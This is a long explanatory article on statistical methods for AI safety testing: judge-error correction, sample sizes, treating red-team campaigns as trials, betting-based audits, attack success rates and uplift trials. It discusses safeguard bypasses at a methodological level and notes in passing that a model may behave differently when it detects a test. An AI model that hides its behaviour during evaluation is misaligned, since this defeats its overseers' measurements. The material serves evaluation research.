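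Whether an interval should account for differences between prompts depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the US standards agency's 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the test without differing significantly on the wider population. A regulator usually needs the generalized figure because users won't send the test's exact prompts.

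NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 (opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, January 2026) also separates variation due to randomness in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want testers to run every task several times and report how much the results vary. They point out that a model that always fails on the same few tasks is easier to fix than one that fails on different tasks each time, even if both have the same average score.

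### When the scorer makes mistakes

Most testers can't afford to pay people to read tens of thousands of answers, so they often use another AI model, the *judge*, to score them. The judge will miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. When harm is rare, false alarms distort the measured rate most, because nearly all the answers are harmless.

Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, a rate of 0.5%. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful answers and about 100 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 1.45%, nearly three times the true one. A larger test would not correct this overestimate, because the judge's error rates would stay the same.

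*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true harm rate, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it passes. The judge then flags a share p of all answers:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

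In the example, this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.5%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates, which people have to measure by scoring some answers themselves. Suppose they check 500 harmless answers and find that the judge flagged five. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 2.3%. The corrected harm rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.2%, even though the main test had 10,000 answers.

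*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which answers people should score to shorten that interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same reasoning to certification. The tester estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human scores, then adjusts the pass mark to limit the risk of certifying a model whose true failure rate is too high.

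Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention* explains an alternative called *prediction-powered inference*. The tester averages the judge's scores over all the answers, then adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) on a random sample scored by both. This removes the judge's bias without separate estimates of its two error rates. For rare harms, it can be less precise than using the human scores alone. If people scored 500 random answers in the example, the standard error would be 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.32 from the human scores alone, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its extra coverage removes.

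For rare harms, people's time is better spent checking every answer that the judge flags. Reading about 145 answers would remove all the false alarms in the example. It would not find the five harmful answers that the judge missed, which are among more than 9,800 unflagged answers. If people also read 500 of those at random, they would have a 77% chance of finding none of the five.

One of the main recommendations in *Best Practice* (2026) is that testers validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. A representative sample is not enough when harmful answers are rare. If the harm rate is 0.5%, a sample of 500 answers contains only about two or three harmful ones, too few to measure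 how many the automated judge misses. The tester also needs a collection with many harmful answers, perhaps from a model without safeguards. If the judge catches only half of them, the upper bound on the harm rate from a test with no flagged answers doubles.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Judge errors can also make two equally safe models look different. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to both models. Suppose the old and new versions each have a true harm rate of 0.5%, but the new one writes longer refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 1.5% of its harmless answers, compared with 1% for the old one. If the tester corrects both versions with the old error rates, the new one appears to have a harm rate of 1.06%, about twice that of the old one.

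Even with perfect scoring, comparisons need large samples because chance affects both results. If p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, the number of prompts for each model is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor depends on how much error the tester accepts. It is 6.18 for a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 prompts per model, which matches Kaur's calculation. A two-sided test needs 4,670. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the one-sided test needs about 12,500 prompts per model.

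The formula assumes that each model gets a separate random sample of prompts. If both models get the same prompts, the tester can make a *paired comparison*, in which only the prompts where exactly one model gives a harmful answer are informative. If b is the share of prompts on which only the old model fails and c is the share on which only the new model fails, the expression in square brackets becomes b + c − (b − c)². The more often the two models fail on the same prompts, the fewer prompts the tester needs. The table shows this for a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, with the same error rates as before.

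| Share of the new model's failures that the old model also has | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% (overlap by chance alone) | 3,679 |
| 50% | 2,467 |
| 80% | 1,725 |
| 100% | 1,230 |

Pairing can therefore reduce the number of prompts needed by up to two-thirds. The figure of 1,230 prompts is slightly too low, because that many would produce only about six disagreements, too few for the formula to be reliable. An exact test, which needs at least five disagreements even if they all favor the same model, would take about 1,340 prompts.

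Randomness in the models' answers reduces the saving. Suppose the old and new models are identical, and so vulnerable to the same prompts, but each gives a harmful answer to such a prompt only one time in ten. With one answer per prompt, the old model will fail on only 10% of the prompts where the new one fails. Sampling several answers per prompt reveals more of the overlap. In a general example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

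Miller recommends pairing two models' scores question by question whenever both have answered the same questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. Under Miller's assumptions, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a difference of three percentage points, which is adequate for many capability tests. They are too few for harm rates around 1%, where halving the rate changes it by only half a percentage point.

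*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds the useful check of comparing two samples from the same model. If the procedure regularly finds a difference between them, the tester has underestimated the noise.

### Which interval to report

Miller computes a 95% interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

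The problem is worse for rare harms. If a test finds no harmful answers, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero. With 100 prompts and a 1% harm rate, this happens 37% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at least that often. For Claude 2's 4 of 328, the normal approximation gives 0.03% to 2.4%, while the exact method gives 0.33% to 3.09%. The approximation therefore puts the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety, too low.

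A large test can still have this problem, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of harmful answers as well as the number of prompts. With 3,000 prompts and a harm rate of one in 1,000, the tester expects three harmful answers, and the 95% interval misses the true rate about 20% of the time. "A few hundred" prompts is therefore a poor threshold for safety tests.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every rate as equally likely. For Claude 2, the Wilson interval is 0.48% to 3.09%. For grouped prompts and paired comparisons, they prefer Bayesian methods. Their main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that those methods assumed. When they changed the true rates, the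 Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than intervals based on the normal approximation.

In AI 800-3, NIST demonstrates a third approach, *generalized linear mixed models*. These give each question its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution, and estimate the difficulties together with the AI models' abilities. HiBayES, a framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian models with a similar layered structure. NIST tested its approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and often got narrower intervals than with simple averages. The approach requires more assumptions, but NIST notes that testers can check some of them against the data.

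Miller's method makes the fewest assumptions about how questions differ, and is adequate when a test has many independent groups and plenty of successes and failures. Mixed models make better use of the data from a complicated test, but with only two or three harmful answers, their assumptions largely determine the result and there is little data to check them against. A regulator can more easily verify an exact interval, or a beta-binomial interval if the prompts come in families.

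Official guidance doesn't settle the choice for safety tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends calculating a test's statistical power, but its guide doesn't cover red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or how to interpret results. AI 800-2 covers analysis and reporting, but only for automated benchmarks.

### What developers publish

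An outsider can apply these methods only if the developer states what it counted as one trial, the number of trials and harmful answers counted that way, how many answers it sampled per prompt, and how the prompts group together. Developers rarely report all of this, and none of the nine developers' documents that Kaur reviewed gives the correlation between its results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a much larger collection of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, covering benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported a result, the outside organisations gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark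 pairs, so outside checks were also rare. When several organisations did report the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

Published error bars may also be unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the correct size, the tester would need four times as many independent trials to achieve the reported precision.

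## What a small red team can and cannot establish

The methods above assume that the tester fixes the requests before the test begins. Expert red teamers adapt each request to the last answer, and stop when they succeed or run out of time. The ordinary sample-size formulas don't apply to this kind of testing, because the attempts are not independent. The share of attempts that succeed doesn't estimate a harm rate either, because users won't send the same mix of requests.

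Stopping at will can also produce false positives. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, a tester who reruns an ordinary significance test after every answer, and stops only when the result is significant, is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the model has nothing wrong with it.

### A campaign is one trial

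An expert's 100 linked attempts count as one trial, called a *campaign*. A second trial must start again without knowledge of the first campaign's results, using a different tester or, for automated software, a different random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting linked attempts separately. If 100 clean attempts were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3%. One clean campaign shows, with the same confidence, only that the next campaign has less than a 95% chance of success. Five clean campaigns lower that bound to 45%.

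A single campaign is enough to show that a model can give a harmful answer, as long as other people can reproduce the answer and confirm that it is harmful. Kaur measures the strength of such a finding as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would produce a false finding. If reviewers would wrongly confirm a harmless answer one time in 200, a confirmed finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 200. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the answer was scored correctly, since instructions for a weapon can look alarming and still not work. After a discovery, experts' time is therefore better spent checking it than looking for more examples.

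### What a failed search shows

A search can fail because the model is safe or because the testers were not good enough. To judge how reassuring the failure is, an official needs to know q₁, the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent failed campaigns, the odds that the model is unsafe change by this factor:

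[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

This is the earlier formula for a clean test set, with campaign success rates in place of harm rates. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It therefore fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 *bits*, the number of times the evidence halves the odds. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide the same evidence, if the unsafe model answered one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and the acceptable model one in 2,000.

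A procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is far less useful. A failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign using the better procedure. The table applies the formula to these and other invented success rates.

| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Evidence in bits | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
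|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 6.34 | 1% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 1 | 0.25 | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | 50% |

A very skilled red team can break almost every model, so when it compares two models, its success rates may be high for both. Its discoveries prove that failures exist, but they do not show that one model is less safe than the other. Government testers may already be close to breaking almost every model they test. Every system that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025 remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

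The time a team needs to defeat a model's safeguards can still distinguish between models. The same report describes the time to find a general way past the safeguards rising from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A team that needs ten minutes to defeat weak safeguards and seven hours to defeat strong ones will defeat both in a two-day exercise. With a one-hour limit, it will defeat only the weak ones, so a failed attempt will be evidence of stronger safeguards.

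### Positive controls and weak elicitation

A red team can estimate q₁ by running the same procedure on a *positive control*, a model known to have the harmful property. Kaur observes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give a failed search.

*Elicitation* means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. A team with little time or expertise might find the problem in only 20% of unsafe models. As the table shows, if that team found no failures, the result would barely change an official's view, yet the team would report it in the same words as an expert team would.

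Measuring q₁ well takes many campaigns. If a team succeeds in all five of its campaigns against a positive control, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 55%. If the true rate is that low, and the team succeeds 10% of the time against acceptable models, a failed campaign halves the odds that a model is unacceptable. A 90% success rate would divide those odds by nine, but showing that the rate is at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successes in 29 campaigns. The testers also should not know which model is the control, since they may search harder if they know there is something to find.

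The right control depends on the claim. CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. The British institute had access to such versions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm. Testing an unguarded model can show that the model has the dangerous knowledge and that the scorers recognise it, but not how good the testers are at defeating safeguards, because there are none to defeat. Measuring that skill requires a model whose safeguards have a known flaw that the testers have not been told about.

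Estimating q₀ is harder still, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable before testing the procedure on it. When no estimate is available, Kaur recommends using an upper limit, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence. Leaving q₀ out of the calculation is equivalent to setting it to zero, which makes a failed search look more reassuring than it is. The control can also mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it detects a test. Testers are also limited to the methods they know, and UK AISI lists the discovery of new elicitation methods among its reasons for retesting a model.

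### Auditing by betting

Zhou and colleagues developed a method that lets testers choose each question based on earlier answers and stop at any time, while still limiting false alarms. The method tests for a *failure mode*, a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of use and on which the system performs below a set standard. In their experiments, the share was 5% and the standard was about 85% accuracy.

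The method tests two opposing null hypotheses, which are assumptions that the data may refute. The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists, so refuting it shows that the system has one. The *auditor's null* is that this auditor's search will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m observations, so refuting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. The two nulls cannot both be true, but both are false if a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it.

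To test the null hypothesis that the model meets the accuracy standard, the auditor places a running bet with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each observation, the auditor picks a group of inputs on which the model might perform poorly, then draws a random question from it. Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in this group is only 60%. A wrong answer has a 40% chance if the auditor is right and a 15% chance if the model just meets the standard, so it multiplies the stake by 40/15, or 2.67. A correct answer multiplies it by 60/85, or 0.71.

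If the true accuracy is 85%, the stake stays at 1 on average. If the accuracy is higher, the stake tends to shrink. The auditor declares a failure mode when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, that threshold is 20. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough to reach it, and if the true accuracy is 60%, reaching it takes a little under 20 questions on average.

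The auditor can stop early because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to leave. If a stake of 1 had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Switching groups doesn't help either, because under the model's null the odds are fair or unfavourable in every group. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee *anytime-valid*. The multipliers are likelihood ratios, as in the sequential test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose, but here the auditor can redirect the search after every answer.

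An auditor rarely knows at the start where a system fails or how badly, so Zhou and colleagues also tried versions in which the auditor revises the guessed accuracy as answers come in and divides the stake among many possible starting points. That way, early guesses about the wrong groups don't use up the whole stake.

Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test can declare a pass before m observations no more often than its permitted error rate, because a search that has found nothing after 30 observations might still find a failure mode by the 40th. The bet against the auditor's null hypothesis therefore starts only at m and grows with correct answers. If that bet is on 95% accuracy, the system needs at least 27 correct answers in a row to pass.

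The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated whether a system answered them correctly. The simulated system met the standard in biology and physics but, in most versions, did worse in chemistry. Across 100 repetitions of each version, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to find the weakness as they went did better than those who followed a plan fixed in advance. The fixed plans often missed it, so the system passed the audit. Those passes were formally correct because they applied only to the search strategies used, but an official could easily mistake one for evidence that the system was sound.

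The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes for 28 categories of information, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and fell below the 83% standard in 11 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Using its most flexible form of betting, it needed fewer observations to detect the failure than every alternative except an auditor that knew the weak categories beforehand.

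The main difficulty for red teams is that the method requires random draws from a group of known size. When testers write their own questions, the conclusion applies to the questions they tend to write, and the failure mode they find may account for much less than 5% of real use. The experiments also used automated auditors, so it is not yet clear how well the method works with human experts.

The method also does not make rare harms easy to rule out. If the standard were 99.9% harmless answers instead of 85% correct ones, a pass would require at least 2,995 clean answers after the budget had run out, the same number as a fixed test requires. The method's advantage is that it finds failures quickly and lets testers follow their judgement while they look. A pass shows that the whole system meets the standard only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that existed, which is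 the condition a positive control is meant to check.

### Estimating what the testers have missed

A red team can use the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, to estimate how likely its next finding is to be a new type of failure, though not how many types remain unseen. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of findings. If a team records 200 findings and 40 of them are the only example of their type, the chance that the next finding is of a new type is about 40/200, or 20%.

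Of the 200 findings, 40 are the only one of their type, so a finding picked at random has a 20% chance of matching none of the other 199. If the next finding comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being a new type. The 20% is a share of findings, so it doesn't directly describe users. If the 200 findings came from 2,000 independent sessions, with at most one finding in each, the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure is 40/2,000, or 2%.

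The estimate is rough for small samples. With 200 findings, its typical error is at most about 5.6 percentage points, according to the worst-case formula in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). Without assumptions about how common each type is, a 95% margin of error is much wider, about 36 points either way under the formula that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work. The true value behind the 20% estimate could then be anywhere from zero to 56%.

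*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the estimate to decide when to release software. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. But in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value only 53% of the time, so a regulator who needs 95% confidence should not treat it as an upper bound.

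The estimate also assumes that findings are independent draws from a fixed source, which is rarely true in red teaming. It falls when testers try many variations of a flaw they have found, because they record the same type repeatedly, and rises when they move on after each discovery, because they record most types only once. A list that records each type of flaw only once is useless for this purpose, because the estimate is always 100%. The estimate also depends on how types are defined, since broad categories produce fewer one-off findings than narrow ones.

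Even when these conditions hold, the estimate reflects how the people or software searched. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas distinguish bugs that users report from bugs found by an automated tool, whose frequency depends on how the tool generates inputs. Only user reports show how likely the next user is to encounter a new bug.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting method to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a type of failure not yet seen. The bound is anytime-valid, so the developer can recalculate it after every session and stop once it falls below a chosen limit. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on real sessions with AI coding agents, drawn from a collection of 5,001. An AI judge had identified failures in the collection, and software had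 grouped them into 538 types. The true chance that the next session would show an unseen type started at about 15%. Showing with 95% confidence that it had fallen below 10% took about 3,045 sessions on average.

That is far more than a small expert team could review by hand. In another version, a cheap but imperfect labeller, such as an AI judge, scores every session, and the developer obtains trusted labels for only a sample. In the experiment, this cut the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 on average but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method can also adjust for a test whose mix of tasks differs from real use, if the developer knows both mixes. However, it treats all failures as equally bad, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the harm from a catastrophic failure too rare to appear in the sample.

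### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teams often summarise their results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that scorers judge to have worked. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, such rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the requests and scoring measure that quantity accurately.

One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one, but for each request the researchers used the most promising of 392 answers from the new method and a single answer from the older one. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be. Repetition also had a large effect in the paper's own experiment with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. When the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests,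 the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although that study used a different scorer.

The requests can also fail to measure what they are meant to. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models. But complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, and for two it clearly would not.

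Scoring errors can make equally vulnerable models appear to differ. In the paper's example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. One attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a simple rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% under an AI judge.

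A regulator comparing two models should ask how many attempts and how much time the testers had for each, whether the same people tested both, and how often the scorer was wrong on each. One confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that a model can produce one, however many attempts it took.

### How large current exercises are

Government exercises before a release often last hours or days. The British institute, for example, had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Today reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to find a way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and got dangerous responses to every malicious prompt it had prepared.

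UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as ongoing and not tied to a single launch. Burges Salmon reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in this work. UK AISI itself reports finding dozens across its 2025 work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI, its American counterpart, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. These findings show that many vulnerabilities existed, but we can't use the counts to rank the companies or the testers without knowing how much effort went into each search.

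Developers can search on a much larger scale with software. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to look for general ways past the safeguards. A search of this size is more likely to find a weakness, but readers can't infer the number of independent trials from the computing time. If each run uses what the software learned in earlier runs, the whole effort may count as a single campaign. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also retested weaknesses found in earlier rounds of testing. Retesting can show that known failures no longer occur, but not that there are no new ones.

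Hours alone are a poor measure of human effort, since six hours with one tester is a much smaller search than six hours with ten. The number of outside organisations also doesn't show how many trials support a conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside testers: the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They would provide five campaigns if they all searched for the same failure without sharing results, but if they divided the risks between them, each conclusion would rest on one campaign.

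## Randomized trials of whether a model makes people more dangerous

A red team can show that a model gives out dangerous instructions, but not whether anyone could follow them or whether the same person would have done just as well with a search engine. Randomized trials can show both. They are slow and expensive, though, and most have been too small to support the conclusions readers draw from them.

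### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to groups. The *treatment group* can use the model and the internet. The *control group* can use only the internet or, in a few trials, a different model. Both groups get the same task, equipment and time. Experts or instruments then score the results, and ideally the experts don't know which group produced them. Participants always know whether they have the model, because a chatbot has no placebo, so some of the measured effect may come from higher expectations or motivation.

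Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the standard analysis keeps everyone in their original group, even people who drop out or barely use the model. Leaving them out would make the comparison unreliable, because the people who persist may be more able than those who quit.

Researchers report the effect in several ways. Suppose 10% of the control group and 20% of the treatment group complete the task. The *risk difference* is 10 percentage points and the *risk ratio* is 2. The *odds ratio* is 2.25, because the odds of success are 1 to 9 (0.11) in the control group and 1 to 4 (0.25) in the treatment group. When the treatment group succeeds more often, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio, so readers need to know whether a headline figure is an odds ratio or a risk ratio.

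The tools the control group may use determine what the trial measures. If the group has only the internet, the trial shows what a model adds to older tools. Giving the group a rival model instead shows what releasing the new model adds to the models people already have. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees found it hard to define a realistic control group now that everyday tools contain AI.

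The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of the second kind. Ten novices worked on a hypothetical biological-weapons plan with Beam, the model under review, and ten others worked on one with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. With ten people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. A finding of no difference in such a trial would not show that either model is harmless. If each new model only has to match its latest rival, the danger can rise steadily without any trial showing it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

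The early trials also compared written plans. In 2023 RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some without. RAND published the results in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' scores for the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. Members of a team share their work, so the trial had only 15 independent results. Also in 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was significant.

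### The Active Site trial

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial tested what they could do rather than how well their safeguards worked.

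The participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two couriers collected samples from both groups and mixed them before scoring, so the scorers could not tell which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues also registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

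They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group to complete the core tasks. Detecting a difference that large takes about 75 people per group, with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%, a smaller gap that would have reduced the power to about 76%. The forecasters were 30 people with strong records in prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

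Five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6%) and four of the 77 with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks. Two of the tasks were much harder than expected. The plan assumed that 58.5% of the control group would assemble DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did.

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the risk ratio for success with a model was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people with models had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

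With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). With five successes in the control group, the treatment group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

People with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, which hints at a benefit. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without one (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). That difference is significant, but the analysis excludes people who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without adjusting the significance threshold.

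They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the treatment group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The 22 comparisons largely repeat one another, as prompts from the same template do.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results of each task inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that access to AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 rather than the observed 0.79, because the model gives weight to the gains on individual tasks. The pooled estimate is probably the best single guess from these data, but they chose the method after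 seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes both no benefit and a large one.

### What a regulator can conclude from it

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised many experts and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. A likelihood ratio shows how large such a change should be. The result is 0.39 times as probable if models double the success rate as it is if they have no effect, when each hypothesis is paired with the control-group success rate that fits it best. An official who thought the two equally likely before the trial should still put the chance of a doubling at 28%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.14, and a 50% chance falls to 12%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a doubling.

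The formula for comparing two models also gives the size of a trial, with people in place of prompts. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, it gives:

n = 7.85 × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] / 0.066² ≈ 318

That is about 640 people in total, more than four times as many as Active Site had. An exact test, which is more reliable with so few successes, would need about 350 people per group.

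Even a trial of that size could show only whether there is evidence of uplift. To clear a model, an official needs the equivalent of a non-inferiority test, which the model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below a margin set before the trial. The table shows how many participants such a test needs if 6.6% of people succeed without the model.

| Aim of the trial | True effect of the model | Power | People per group |
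|---|---|---|---|
| Detect uplift | Doubles success | 80% | 318 |
| Detect uplift | Doubles success | 95% | 526 |
| Rule out a doubling | None | 80% | About 460 |
| Rule out a doubling | Raises success by a fifth | 80% | About 775 |

The last row is the most realistic for a useful model. A small true benefit uses up part of the margin, so the interval has to be narrower.

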